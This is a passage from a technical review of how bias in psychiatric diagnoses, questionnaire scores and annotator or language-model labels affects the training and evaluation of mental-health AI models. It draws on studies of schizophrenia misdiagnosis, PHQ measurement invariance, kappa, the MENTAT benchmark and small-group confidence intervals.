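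These percentages would be the label's sensitivity if every woman who reported symptoms was ill. The records would then miss 111 of every 200 ill white women and 146 of every 200 ill Black women. That assumption is too strong, because the survey relied on a question about depression in pregnancy and two short questions about recent mood. Hall and colleagues also counted a diagnosis only if it appeared in one hospital claim or two outpatient claims, which misses more women in a group that has fewer appointments. They cite another survey, in seven parts of the United States, that found no racial gap when women reported their own diagnoses. The gap could therefore depend partly on how researchers look for a diagnosis, but labels taken from claims would still contain it.

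#### What the labels alone cannot settle

The formula for the share labelled ill can be turned around:

base rate = (share labelled ill − (1 − label specificity)) ÷ (label sensitivity + label specificity − 1)

In group B, 16% of people have the label. If the label's sensitivity is 0.6, the base rate is 0.11 ÷ 0.55 = 20%, or 200 ill people. If it is 0.9, the base rate is 0.11 ÷ 0.85 = 13%, or about 129 ill people. The same 160 labels could therefore come from a group with as much illness as group A and many missed cases, or from a healthier group with few missed cases. Researchers need evidence from outside the dataset to decide between these possibilities.

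### Schizophrenia diagnoses in Black Americans

Psychiatrists in the United States have long faced this ambiguity with schizophrenia, which may be overdiagnosed in Black people. In *Meta-analysis of Black vs. White racial disparity in schizophrenia diagnosis*, Olbert, Nagendra and Buck (2018) combined 55 studies and found that the odds of a schizophrenia diagnosis were 2.42 times as high for Black people as for white people. This odds ratio was 2.43 in studies with unstructured assessments and 1.77 in those with structured interviews, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a later review, *Ethnoracial Risk Variation Across the Psychosis Continuum in the US*, van der Ven, Olino and colleagues (2024) found a ratio of 2.07. The results varied greatly between studies, many of which had a substantial risk of bias.

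#### Diagnoses with race concealed

The disparity alone does not show whether clinicians misdiagnose Black patients. *Race, Gender, and Psychiatrists' Diagnosis and Treatment of Major Depression* warns that inferring bias only from unequal rates of diagnosis is hazardous. A better test is to have someone assess the same patients without knowing their race.

Strakowski, Keck and colleagues (2003), in *Ethnicity and Diagnosis in Patients With Affective Disorders*, recruited 195 Black and white patients with psychotic symptoms at a hospital in Cincinnati. Each patient received three diagnoses. The first came from the hospital psychiatrist and the second from a structured interview. For the third, two researchers removed every reference to race from the interview transcript and medical records, and rewrote the patient's speech in neutral English. Two expert psychiatrists then reviewed the edited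 material and agreed on a diagnosis. When the experts guessed patients' race, they did no better than chance.

The experts diagnosed 79 patients with a mood disorder, which was bipolar disorder in 67 cases and major depression in the other 12. Many of these patients had a different diagnosis from people who knew their race:

| | Black men | Black women | White men | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
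| Mood disorder, according to the experts | 17 | 22 | 25 | 15 |
| Of these, schizophrenia spectrum or schizoaffective disorder according to the hospital | 8 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| The same, according to the structured interview | 8 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

If the experts were right, the hospital wrongly gave one of these diagnoses to 47% of the Black men and 15% of everyone else. The structured interview did no better for Black men, although the interviewers had agreed almost perfectly with an experienced psychiatrist in practice sessions. High agreement between raters does not rule out a shared bias.

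Strakowski and colleagues had expected certain hallucinations and delusions, which psychiatrists once considered typical of schizophrenia, to be the explanation. Adjusting for these symptoms made almost no difference. A later look at the data suggested another cause. The interviewers concluded that 47% of the Black men had been psychotic at times without significant mood symptoms, while the experts put this at 15%. The interviewers also thought that only 24% had had periods of recovery, compared with 59% according to the experts. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so this evidence is only tentative.

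The experts never met the patients, so they may have missed something visible in the room. But if something visible had pointed to schizophrenia, the hospital psychiatrists and the interviewers should have given schizophrenia-spectrum diagnoses to mostly the same men, and the men they chose were partly different. A more serious limit is that the analysis covers only people the experts diagnosed with a mood disorder, so it cannot show how often the hospital mistook a schizophrenia-spectrum disorder for a mood disorder.

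Gara, Vega and colleagues (2012), in *Influence of Patient Race and Ethnicity on Clinical Assessment*, used a similar design with 610 patients at six sites. After they controlled for the experts' race-blind diagnosis of mood disorder, as well as for age, sex, income, education and site, the odds of a schizophrenia diagnosis were still 2.7 times as high for Black patients as for white patients. The two groups had equally severe depression and mania, but Black patients had more severe psychosis, so part of the gap in diagnosis may reflect a real difference in symptoms.

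#### A chart study in New Jersey

*A Naturalistic Study of Racial Disparities in Diagnoses* (2018) looked for missed depression in the records of 1,657 outpatients at Rutgers University clinics. The clinics had to give every new patient the PHQ-9, whatever the diagnosis. Among patients with a schizophrenia diagnosis, 8 of 43 Black patients (19%) and 2 of 80 white patients (3%) scored 15 or more, which suggests fairly severe depression. Black and white patients with schizoaffective disorder, a diagnosis that already takes mood into account, did not differ significantly.

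The result fits the idea that clinicians overlook mood symptoms in Black patients, but it is based on ten people. Only about half to two thirds of patients with such scores have major depression, and the records did not show whether the low mood came before or after the psychosis.

The clinics diagnosed schizophrenia in 7.2% of the Black patients (43 of 599) and 7.6% of the white patients (80 of 1,058), so the overall rates were nearly the same. If clinicians did misdiagnose some Black patients, comparing these rates would not have revealed it.

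### Misdiagnosis or a real difference in illness

There is also evidence that psychosis is more common among Black Americans. Van der Ven and colleagues reviewed surveys of psychotic experiences, such as hearing voices, in people outside psychiatric care. In one set of national surveys with 16,423 participants, 15.3% of Black and 9.7% of white respondents reported such experiences. A clinician's prejudice cannot affect these answers. Van der Ven and colleagues argue that exposure to discrimination, trauma and poverty contributes to the difference.

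Questionnaires can also have problems. On one screening questionnaire in the review, Black people who were not at high risk of psychosis rated themselves at least as severely as people who were. If respondents differ in how they understand a question about suspicion or being watched, or if they have good reason to answer yes, some of the survey gap is also measurement error.

The best evidence for a real difference comes from research that followed people from birth, as *From Womb to Neighborhood* (2021) also concludes. *Race and risk of schizophrenia in a US birth cohort* (Bresnahan and colleagues, 2007) studied children whose mothers had joined a Californian health plan before giving birth between 1959 and 1966. The rate of schizophrenia-spectrum disorders was 3.27 times as high among Black people as among white people. After adjustment for the family's socioeconomic status at birth, the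 ratio fell to 1.92 (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 4.28). Unequal childhood circumstances may therefore explain part of the difference, but the interval is too wide to say how much. Following people from birth avoids the bias of studying only those who go to a hospital, but it does not remove bias from the diagnosis itself.

A rough calculation suggests how much misdiagnosis could explain. According to the hospital in Cincinnati, 5 of the 39 Black patients with a mood disorder (13%) and 2 of the 40 white ones (5%) had a schizophrenia-spectrum disorder, leaving out schizoaffective disorder. Suppose that a hospital has 1,000 psychotic patients of each race, of whom 400 have a mood disorder and 600 have schizophrenia and the correct diagnosis. Errors at these rates would add 51 false schizophrenia labels for Black patients and 20 for white patients:

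odds ratio = (651 ÷ 349) ÷ (620 ÷ 380) = 1.14

If 800 of each 1,000 patients had a mood disorder, the ratio would be about 1.4. Both figures are well below the pooled ratios of 2.07 and 2.42. The error rates for men alone give ratios of 1.4 and 2.1, so misdiagnosis could account for most of the gap among men in some clinics. The error rates are based on seven misdiagnosed patients, so the calculation shows only that neither explanation is obviously sufficient.

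Both explanations are probably partly right. The studies with race concealed are good evidence that some Black men with mood disorders receive the wrong diagnosis, and the birth cohort makes it hard to attribute the whole disparity to misdiagnosis. A model trained on the recorded diagnoses would learn to overlook bipolar disorder in Black men, but relabelling patients until both groups have the same rate of schizophrenia would erase a real difference. It is safer to reassess a sample of the patients.

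### Whether the PHQ measures the same thing in every group

A questionnaire avoids the clinician's judgement, but it can still favour some groups. It has measurement invariance if people who are equally depressed tend to give the same answers whatever group they belong to. Researchers usually test this with a model of each item:

answer = starting level + loading × depression + random variation

An item's loading is how strongly answers to it rise with depression. Researchers first check that the items form the same pattern in each group, then that the loadings are equal, and finally that the starting levels are equal. Total scores are comparable between groups only if all three conditions hold.

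Suppose many people in one group work nights and score one point higher on the sleep item regardless of mood. If 24 of 100 people in the group would score 10 or more on the PHQ-8 without the extra point, and the extra point moves another 8 from 9 to 10, the number labelled as depressed rises by a third, from 24 to 32.

Several tests have been reassuring. *Valid group comparisons can be made with the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9)* found measurement invariance in Peru across sex, age, education, socioeconomic status, area of residence and marital status. It also cites studies that found invariance across sex among American students and Spanish primary care patients.

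Studies of Dutch patients at high risk of depression had different results. In one, sleep problems were more closely tied to depression in women, and loss of interest was more closely tied to it in men. Another, *Measurement invariance testing of the PHQ-9 in a multi-ethnic population in Europe*, compared Surinamese and Dutch men. The item about moving slowly or being restless had a higher loading among the Surinamese men, who also needed to be more depressed before they endorsed it. That item asks about two opposite problems at once, and people in a trial of the questionnaire found it very hard to answer, so the researchers split it in two for their survey.

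The Peruvian article suggests that differences between women and men grow as depression becomes more severe. If so, the reassuring results from general populations may not apply to the small clinical datasets used for fine-tuning, where many participants are severely ill. Those datasets are also too small for testing measurement invariance, for which Lee, Kang and colleagues (2023) used data from 5,347 Korean adults in *Measurement invariance of the patient health questionnaire-9 depression scale*.

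Yee and colleagues had two psychologists translate their questionnaire into Malay and a language expert translate it back. Scores on the Malay and English versions matched almost perfectly, but only people who understand both languages can complete both versions, so the match is weak evidence of how well the Malay version works for people who speak only Malay.

A questionnaire that passes every test can still produce biased labels. If shame leads people in one group to understate all their symptoms to a similar degree, their answers look just like those of a less depressed group. The tests compare items with one another, so they can detect one item that is out of line with the others but not a shift that affects them all.

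### Comparisons without a perfect standard

Psychiatry has no blood test or scan that settles a diagnosis. Strakowski and colleagues treat the agreement of two experts as the best available standard, but experts can be wrong. A label's sensitivity may therefore seem meaningless, since nobody knows who is truly ill.

Given this objection, we can't calculate exact error rates, but we can still make several useful comparisons. One is to give psychiatrists transcripts that differ only in whether they state the patient's race. If the psychiatrists diagnose schizophrenia more often when they know that a patient is Black, then race is affecting the label, whichever diagnosis is correct. The Cincinnati study came close to this design, although its interviewers also met the patients and the experts did not.

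Strakowski and colleagues advise against concealing a patient's cultural background in ordinary care because clinicians need it to interpret symptoms. Rewriting speech in neutral English can also remove evidence. For example, changing "I be tired" to "I'm tired" loses the indication that the tiredness is habitual.

Researchers can also compare two imperfect labels for the same people, as the New Jersey study did with diagnoses and PHQ-9 scores. If the labels disagree much more often in one group, at least one measures the condition differently in that group. The comparison doesn't show which one, and it can miss a bias that both labels share. Waiting for a later diagnosis may not help, because Strakowski and colleagues cite evidence that clinicians are more likely to change a Black patient's diagnosis from a mood disorder to schizophrenia over time.

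Finally, researchers can calculate how a model's results would change under different assumptions about the labels. For the model that copied its labels perfectly, the true sensitivity in group B is 60% if 60% of ill people were labeled ill, and 90% if 90% were. Publishing that range would be more honest than publishing the model's score of 100%.

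## How annotators shape the labels

Label errors depend on who assigns the labels and how. Researchers usually write a guideline, train annotators to apply it, have them rate the same material independently, and settle disagreements. The dataset often contains only the agreed label, so bias from any of these steps is hard to find afterwards.

### From guideline to consensus

Annotation guidelines determine what annotators count as evidence. For *Using LLMs to Aid Annotation and Collection of Clinically-Enriched Data* (Aich, Quynh and colleagues, 2025), clinicians scored transcripts of 644 people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or neither. The participants had acted out two scenes, meeting a new neighbour and complaining to a landlord about a leaking pipe. The guideline linked fluency to fewer long pauses and fillers such as "umm", so someone speaking a second language could get a low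 score for reasons unrelated to illness. The score for social appropriateness depends on how bluntly a tenant is expected to complain, which varies between cultures.

Training brings annotators' ratings closer together, often by comparing them with an experienced colleague's. If that colleague underrates depression in men, the trainees can learn to do the same.

Having annotators rate independently reveals disagreements only if their judgments are really separate. Two people who have both read "known schizophrenia" in a referral letter could make the same error as a result. The final discussion then replaces disagreements with an agreed label, which doesn't show whether the discussion corrected a mistake or the more senior person got their way. Aich and colleagues used only the agreed labels, and Weber and colleagues did not report how often their raters had to negotiate a joint score.

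### Cohen's kappa

Inter-rater reliability is how far independent annotators agree. A plain percentage is too generous, because two people who label at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose that two annotators rate 100 transcripts, with these invented results:

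| | B: depressed | B: not depressed |
|---|---|---|
| A: depressed | 30 | 10 |
| A: not depressed | 10 | 50 |

Suppose two annotators agree on 80 of 100 transcripts. Each labels 40% of people as depressed, so by chance they would agree on "depressed" for 16% (0.4 × 0.4) and on "not depressed" for 36% (0.6 × 0.6), or 52% in total. Kappa is their agreement beyond chance (0.80 − 0.52 = 0.28) divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance (1 − 0.52 = 0.48), which is 0.58.

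The base rate affects kappa too. If two annotators agree on 90% of transcripts and each labels half the people as depressed, kappa is 0.80. If each labels only 10% as depressed, the same 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.44. A lower kappa in one subgroup may therefore only mean that a smaller share of its members are ill.

An overall kappa can also hide that annotators are guessing about one group. Suppose the annotators each label half of every group as depressed, and they agree on 76 of 80 majority transcripts but only 10 of 20 from a minority. Kappa is 0.72 overall, but 0.90 for the majority and 0 for the minority.

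Separate kappas would reveal that problem, but not a prejudice that the annotators share. Suppose a dataset has 50 women and 50 men, with 20 depressed people in each group. Both annotators recognise every depressed woman, but they dismiss irritability in men as bad temper and miss the same 10 depressed men. They agree about all 100 people, so kappa is 1 overall and for each gender, yet the label's sensitivity is only 50% for men. The structured interviews in Strakowski and colleagues' study may be a real example.

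### How far clinicians agree on a diagnosis

The field trials for DSM-5 tested agreement under fairly ordinary conditions. According to *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013), two clinicians interviewed the same patient on separate occasions at one of 11 academic centres, using their usual methods. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, compare the results with those for DSM-III, the 1980 edition that introduced explicit diagnostic criteria:

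| Diagnosis | Kappa, DSM-III trials | Kappa, DSM-5 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.83 (all mood disorders together) | 0.56 |
| Major depression | 0.83 (all mood disorders together) | 0.28 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.72 | 0.20 |

Standards for agreement between raters also fell. In the 1970s, leading researchers called a kappa satisfactory only if it was above 0.7, but in the DSM-5 trials, a kappa of 0.40 to 0.59 counted as "good".

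Part of the disagreement comes from the patients, who may describe themselves differently on another day. *A critique of International Classification of Diseases 11th Revision criteria* notes that the reliability studies for ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification, avoided this by having two clinicians attend the same interview. Fixed questions only partly solve this problem. *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* found kappas from 0.90 for PTSD to 0.30 for social anxiety disorder when trained interviewers asked 60 people the same questions twice, about nine days apart.

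Boberg and colleagues removed differences between interviews by using written cases. They asked 1,038 doctors in 19 countries to choose from 30 diagnoses, and most doctors assessed two of nine cases. Pairs of doctors agreed 54.9% of the time, compared with 13.1% expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that allows for many raters, was therefore (54.9 − 13.1) ÷ (100 − 13.1) = 0.48. Psychiatrists did not agree significantly more than trainees, and experience made no significant difference.

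The doctors mostly agreed on the clear cases of bipolar disorder (94%) and depression (88%), but they disagreed about schizophrenia. In one schizophrenia case, 41% diagnosed obsessive-compulsive disorder and only 37% schizophrenia. In another, they were almost evenly split between personality disorder and schizophrenia, and in a third, a quarter chose bipolar disorder. These results cast doubt on the view in the editorial *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5* that the old difficulty of separating schizophrenia from bipolar and schizoaffective disorder was largely resolved.

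Because the errors follow patterns, asking more doctors would not necessarily correct them. A majority vote among a thousand similar doctors would probably still label the first case as obsessive-compulsive disorder. An "error" here is a diagnosis that differs from the reference diagnosis, which Boberg and colleagues set by consensus and which therefore has the weaknesses of any expert label.

### The best score a model can reach

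Disagreement between annotators limits how well a model can score against their labels. Suppose that half the patients are ill, and that two annotators are each right with probability a, make independent errors and err equally often in both directions. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

observed agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Chance agreement is ½, so kappa = (2a − 1)², which gives:

a = (1 + √kappa) ÷ 2

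A perfect model matches an annotator's labels only when the annotator is right, so its expected accuracy against those labels equals the annotator's accuracy, a. This is 76% with the DSM-5 kappa for depression (0.28) and 84% with the kappa for schizophrenia (0.46). Under these assumptions, a model that scored 90% against one clinician's depression diagnoses would have to be predicting some of the clinician's errors as well as the illness.

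These percentages are rough because the patients in the trials did not fit the assumptions exactly. Annotators who read the same transcript should also agree more than clinicians who interview patients separately, and a consensus can remove some random errors. But if annotators share a prejudice, kappa overstates how often they are right, and a model can score higher by learning the prejudice.

The limit on measured accuracy can differ between groups. If kappa is 0.64 in one group and 0.36 in another, a perfect model would appear 90% accurate in the first and 80% accurate in the second.

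### What a single label leaves out

Suppose that six of ten clinicians diagnose depression and a majority vote turns this into the label "depressed". A model that gives a 60% probability of depression then has a cross-entropy loss of 0.51, while one that gives 99% has a loss of 0.01. Training therefore pushes the model towards a certainty that the clinicians did not have. If the label is instead a 60% probability of depression, the losses are 0.67 and 1.85, and the loss is lowest when the model gives 60%.

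Majority voting can also override the same annotators repeatedly. If only one of three annotators speaks AAVE, and only that person recognises a swear word as friendly, the other two will always outvote the best-informed annotator.

#### How MENTAT keeps the disagreement

In *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025) preserved such disagreements in MENTAT, a set of 203 multiple-choice questions about psychiatric practice. American doctors wrote the questions without help from a language model. One doctor drafted each question and another checked it. They removed demographic details that should not affect the decision. Where applicable, they added placeholders for age and ethnicity and made female, male and non-binary versions.

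Questions on diagnosis, treatment and monitoring have one correct answer, but the 57 on triage (how urgently a patient needs care, and where) and documentation are deliberately ambiguous. Eight doctors rated the validity of the five answers to each of these questions from 0 to 100. They produced 657 sets of ratings, or about 11.5 per question, so some doctors must have rated the same question more than once.

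Lamparth and colleagues converted these ratings into preferences with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer i a strength βᵢ:

probability of preferring answer i to answer j = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))

If two answers have strengths of 1.2 and 0.5, a doctor prefers the stronger one 67% of the time. The full model also adjusts for each doctor's rating habits, such as how sharply they separate good answers from bad ones. The strengths then become five probabilities that add up to 100%. Agreement on individual questions ranged from slightly worse than chance to an alpha of 0.8, and the researchers kept even the most disputed questions. Only the plainly wrong answers were not open to disagreement, because a single expert set their probability to zero.

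#### How models did on MENTAT

Lamparth and colleagues tested 22 models and left one out of the averages because it did no better than random guessing, which would be right 20% of the time.

| Task | All 21 models | OpenAI and Anthropic models |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 77% | 91% |
| Treatment | 74% | 92% |
| Monitoring | 65% | 79% |
| Triage | 51% | 48% |
| Documentation | 44% | 46% |

The low scores for triage and documentation are hard to interpret. Some of the companies' models do not provide probabilities, so the comparison counts only one answer as correct even where doctors disagreed, and the disagreement recorded in the ratings is lost. The article also does not report doctors' own accuracy on the same measure, which would be a useful comparison.

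The models fine-tuned for medicine or mental health did no better than similar general models. MMedS-Llama-3-8B, trained on web text and model-written clinical tasks, scored 58% overall, and its base model scored 65%. MentaLLaMA and Llama 2 both scored 39%, while MedGemma scored 69% and Gemma 3 scored 71%. These differences are within the margin of error. They are also weak evidence about fine-tuning on clinicians' decisions, because Lamparth and colleagues could not find an open model trained for that purpose. All the models are at least a year old, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

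Changing only the patient's details changed the accuracy:

| Patient described as | Diagnosis | Treatment | Monitoring | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 85% | 86% | 71% | 51% |
| Male | 84% | 88% | 81% | 59% |
| Non-binary | 81% | 87% | 74% | 34% |
| White | 84% | 88% | 75% | 56% |
| Black | 86% | 90% | 78% | 46% |
| African American | 89% | 83% | 70% | 46% |
| Hispanic | 87% | 79% | 63% | 44% |
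| Asian | 87% | 83% | 79% | 47% |
| Native American | 86% | 90% | 73% | 57% |

No group had the lowest accuracy on every task. "Black" and "African American" often describe the same people, yet accuracy differed between the two labels by seven points for treatment and eight for monitoring, so the models were sensitive to the wording as well as to the group. Accuracy on diagnosis was 90% for patients aged 18 to 33 and 76% for those aged 49 to 65. The age comparison is less reliable because the ages were chosen at random, so each age band contained a somewhat different mix of questions.

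Lamparth and colleagues describe the differences as statistically significant, but their margins of error are probably too narrow. In their averages, they treat the models as separate measurements, although all the models answered the same questions, only about 25 of which concerned triage. The documentation scores are another reason for caution, since they ranged from 24% to 38% across the six ethnic groups, all below the 44% in the main test, where ethnicity was random. The drop for non-binary patients in triage is large enough to deserve a follow-up with more questions.

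### What annotators bring with them

In *Scoping review on natural language processing applications in counselling and psychotherapy*, Laricheva, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe annotation bias as arising when annotators systematically choose wrong labels because they lack training or hold opposing views. This description leaves out well-trained annotators who agree with one another but are wrong about the same patients. Only a third of the 41 articles in the review addressed bias and generalisability.

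Psychiatrists trained in different countries can diagnose the same patient differently. Around 1970, American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than British ones, who were more likely to diagnose mood disorders. The two groups disagreed even after watching the same videotaped interviews, so differences between their patients cannot be the whole explanation. All nine of MENTAT's doctors practise in the United States, and Lamparth and colleagues advise against using the dataset elsewhere because decisions such as involuntary admission depend on local law.

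What annotators know about a patient can affect their labels as much as their own background does. For schizophrenia, the best evidence of this comes from the studies that concealed the patient's race. In MENTAT, doctors' ratings did not differ significantly with the gender of the patient in the question, but Lamparth and colleagues say they would need more ratings to rule out a bias.

Bias in an earlier diagnosis can carry over into an annotator's label. Valentine and colleagues cite evidence that Black patients in the United States are more likely than others to get their first schizophrenia diagnosis in an emergency department, where clinicians must decide quickly. An annotator who later sees that diagnosis may interpret an ambiguous remark as psychotic. If a second annotator sees it and does the same, kappa rises. As a precaution, researchers can hide race and earlier diagnoses for a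 first rating, then reveal them and record any change. Annotators can still consider a patient's cultural background, and researchers can measure how it affects the ratings.

#### Stigmatising language in notes

Annotators who work from health records also read other clinicians' opinions of the patient. Most research on how clinicians word these opinions comes from general medicine. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* (Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou, 2022) found stigmatising language in 2.5% of 48,651 hospital admission notes, and more often in notes about non-Hispanic Black patients. At that rate, a dataset of 200 notes would contain about five examples, too few to compare groups.

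Some stigmatising language is subtle. *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation*, a review, describes notes that make patients look unsophisticated by quoting their informal speech, such as a wound that "busted open". In one study it covers, doctors' notes about Black patients had up to 50% higher odds of containing stigmatising language or wording that questioned the patient's account. In psychiatry, such doubt could affect whether an annotator treats a report of police harassment as an experience or a delusion, though these studies did not test this.

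In *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes*, Black patients had higher odds than White patients of being described in stigmatising language, but also in language that respected their preferences or autonomy. The closest evidence from psychiatry comes from Valentine and colleagues, who linked negative sentences to schizophrenia diagnoses, though this link may partly reflect severity of illness.

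### Labels written by language models

Researchers increasingly use language models for annotation. The models are cheap and not subject to fatigue, but their labels can carry biases from their original training, the prompt or the clinicians whose work they imitate.

Aich and colleagues compared two of these routes. They fine-tuned T5, a small Google model, on the clinicians' scores for interest, fluency, clarity, focus and social appropriateness, and also asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o to score the transcripts. T5's typical error ranged from 0.76 to 1.33 points, depending on the diagnosis and the scene, while the GPT models' errors ranged from 1.44 to 1.70. The article's comparison shows a much larger lead, with errors of 0 to 0.2 for T5, but those figures do not appear to be errors against the clinicians' scores, because they almost exactly match the differences between two versions of the researchers'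 own system.

The small model had an advantage because it learned from the same clinicians whose scores were used to test it. It could have learned their habits along with their expertise, including any tendency to mark down people who speak hesitantly in a second language. The clinicians' agreement (kappa of at least 0.85) does not rule this out, and the article reports errors by diagnosis but not by gender or ethnicity.

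Agreement with human labels is a similarly incomplete check. In *BanglishDepYT* (2026), a small model labelled Bengali social media text for depression, with a kappa of 0.61 against human labels. Training on the added labels improved the final classifier, but the overall kappa could hide much weaker agreement for some users. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), GPT-4 labelled distorted patterns of thinking more consistently than humans did, and its labels gave better results in training. However, consistent labels are easier for a model to learn whether or not they are right. When three experts judged 101 examples on which the GPT-4 and human labels differed, they split almost evenly between the two. The experts also agreed little with one another, with pairwise kappas of 0.44, 0.16 and 0.11.

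#### The choice of model as a source of bias

Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, tested how much ratings of the DAIC-WOZ interviews depend on the model that produces them. Lin combined 11 open models with different prompts, answer formats and scoring rules to make 880 "raters", and compared their PHQ-8 estimates with participants' own answers. By those answers, 57 of the 189 participants scored 10 or more, whereas Junias and colleagues counted 42 in almost the same group. This difference strengthens the suspicion about the labels Junias and colleagues used.

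The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variation in scores, while stable differences between participants explained 10.5%. Even among raters with an AUC of at least 0.70, two chosen at random made different flagging decisions for 40% of participants. Reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", typically changed the share of people flagged by 21 percentage points.

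Differences between raters affected comparisons between women and men. Women reported slightly more symptoms in the questionnaire, but the difference could be due to chance. However, 16% of the raters gave men the higher average, and the labels from 14% showed a statistically significant gender difference that was absent from the self-reports. Researchers who used a single rater could therefore create or reverse a gender gap without noticing. Raters also flagged talkative participants more often than their PHQ-8 scores would predict, which could inflate the labels of any group that gives longer answers.

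Lin found that a model rater's consistency across the eight symptoms was unrelated to its accuracy. Human raters can also agree on a wrong answer. Resetting the thresholds with 40 participants' questionnaire scores raised accuracy from 61% to 75% and halved the disagreement between raters, to 20%. The models had at most 21 billion parameters and did not reason in writing before they answered, so stronger models may do better. No clinicians rated the same transcripts, so the study cannot show whether people would have disagreed less.

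#### Tests by race and gender

*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) changed a model's representation of a patient's race without changing the clinical note. The researchers copied part of the model's internal response to "The patient is Black" or "The patient is White" into its processing of a hospital summary. The model then rated the risk of depression higher for Black patients. The study also cites evidence that models can infer race from notes stripped of every explicit mention of it, so removing those mentions is not enough to make an annotator race-blind.

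The direction and size of such biases vary with the task. Sakai and colleagues describe an experiment by Bouguettaya and colleagues in which four models gave mostly the same psychiatric diagnoses whatever the patient's race, but often changed the recommended treatment when the patient was African American. Sakai and colleagues also cite a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed gender bias, particularly against women, when diagnosing two personality disorders. These experiments tested models' judgements, but none fine-tuned another model on the resulting labels and measured its errors by group.

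Results from outside psychiatry are more reassuring. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared three models with human annotators on four tasks. The models' agreement with the humans depended mainly on how much the humans disagreed with each other, not on their demographic group, and the researchers concluded that models could label social science data without substantially harming how groups are represented. This conclusion is about whose opinions the models match, but the main risk in a clinical dataset is that models rate some groups of patients differently from others. To check for this, clinicians need to rate a sample from each group without seeing the model's labels.

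## Measuring errors in groups of a few people

Even with sound labels, a score for a small group can be almost meaningless. If a group includes three ill people, a model's measured sensitivity can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and the result depends heavily on who happened to take part.

### How wide the intervals are

A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If researchers repeated a study many times with new people, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Take the three depressed Hispanic participants whom Junias and colleagues' model missed. If its true sensitivity for such people is s, it misses all three with probability (1 − s)³. The upper limit of the exact interval is the value at which this probability falls to 2.5%:

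(1 − s)³ = 0.025, so s = 1 − 0.29 = 71%

The interval therefore runs from 0 to 71%.

The usual textbook formula for the margin of error fails in groups this small. The formula is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the measured sensitivity and n is the number of ill people. When p is 0, the margin is also 0, even if the group has only three ill people. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3 to 100 examples and found that intervals based on this formula are usually too narrow. They recommend the Wilson interval, an approximation that works well in small samples, or a Bayesian interval. Exact intervals are safe but somewhat too wide.

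| Ill people detected | Exact 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0–71% | 0–56% |
| 4 of 5 | 28–99% | 38–96% |
| 8 of 10 | 44–97% | 49–94% |
| 16 of 20 | 56–94% | 58–92% |

### How many people a comparison needs

The textbook formula is good enough for planning larger studies. Turned around, it gives the number of ill people needed for a chosen margin:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ margin²

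Estimating a sensitivity of 80% to within 10 points requires 3.84 × 0.16 ÷ 0.01, or about 62 ill people. If one in ten members of the group is ill, the study needs 620 participants from that group. A margin of 5 points would require 2,460. Specificity is much easier to measure, because 558 of the 620 participants are well. A study can therefore estimate a group's false alarm rate quite precisely while its estimate of how many ill people the model misses remains very uncertain.

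Comparing two groups takes more people, because the uncertainties of both add up:

margin = 1.96 × √(p_A(1 − p_A) ÷ n_A + p_B(1 − p_B) ÷ n_B)

If a model detects 16 of 20 ill people in group A and 12 of 20 in group B, the gap is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −8 to 48. Narrowing the margin of error to 10 points would take 154 ill people in each group. Adding people only to the larger group hardly helps. If group B has ten ill people, the margin stays above 30 points no matter how many group A has.

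Studying combinations of attributes requires even more people. For example, testing whether the gap between women and men is larger in one ethnic group than in another involves four sensitivities. If all four are near 80%, estimating the difference between the two gaps with a margin of error of 10 percentage points requires 246 ill people in each of the four groups, or 984 in total.

A dataset large enough to build a model can be far too small to check the model's errors by group. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* gives an example from kidney medicine, in which a standard calculation gave a minimum of 511 patients. A random sample of that size would include about 370 White, 40 Black, 18 Hispanic and 13 Asian patients. If one in ten were ill, researchers would have to judge the model's sensitivity for Asian patients from one or two people. *meval* (2025), a software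 toolbox for analysing errors by group, lets users set a minimum group size and limit how many attributes they combine. This keeps meaningless scores out of the results, but it also leaves out the smallest groups.

### Repeated runs do not add patients

Published scores often come with a much narrower ± figure. Weber and colleagues report an average error of 0.7 ± 0.15 points for inner tension, where 0.15 is the standard deviation over the five folds of their cross-validation. This measures how much the score varied within one dataset, so it is not a margin of error for new patients.

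If a group includes only three people with the condition and a model misses all three in each of 100 training runs, its sensitivity is 0% every time and the spread across runs is zero. More runs reduce the uncertainty due to random variation in training, but not the uncertainty due to testing on only three people.

Some researchers go further and divide the spread by the square root of the number of folds, as if each fold were a separate study. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) explains that this formula assumes independent results, but folds share training data. With five folds, any two training sets share three quarters of their examples. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found that, across 1,833 datasets, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 55% of the time.

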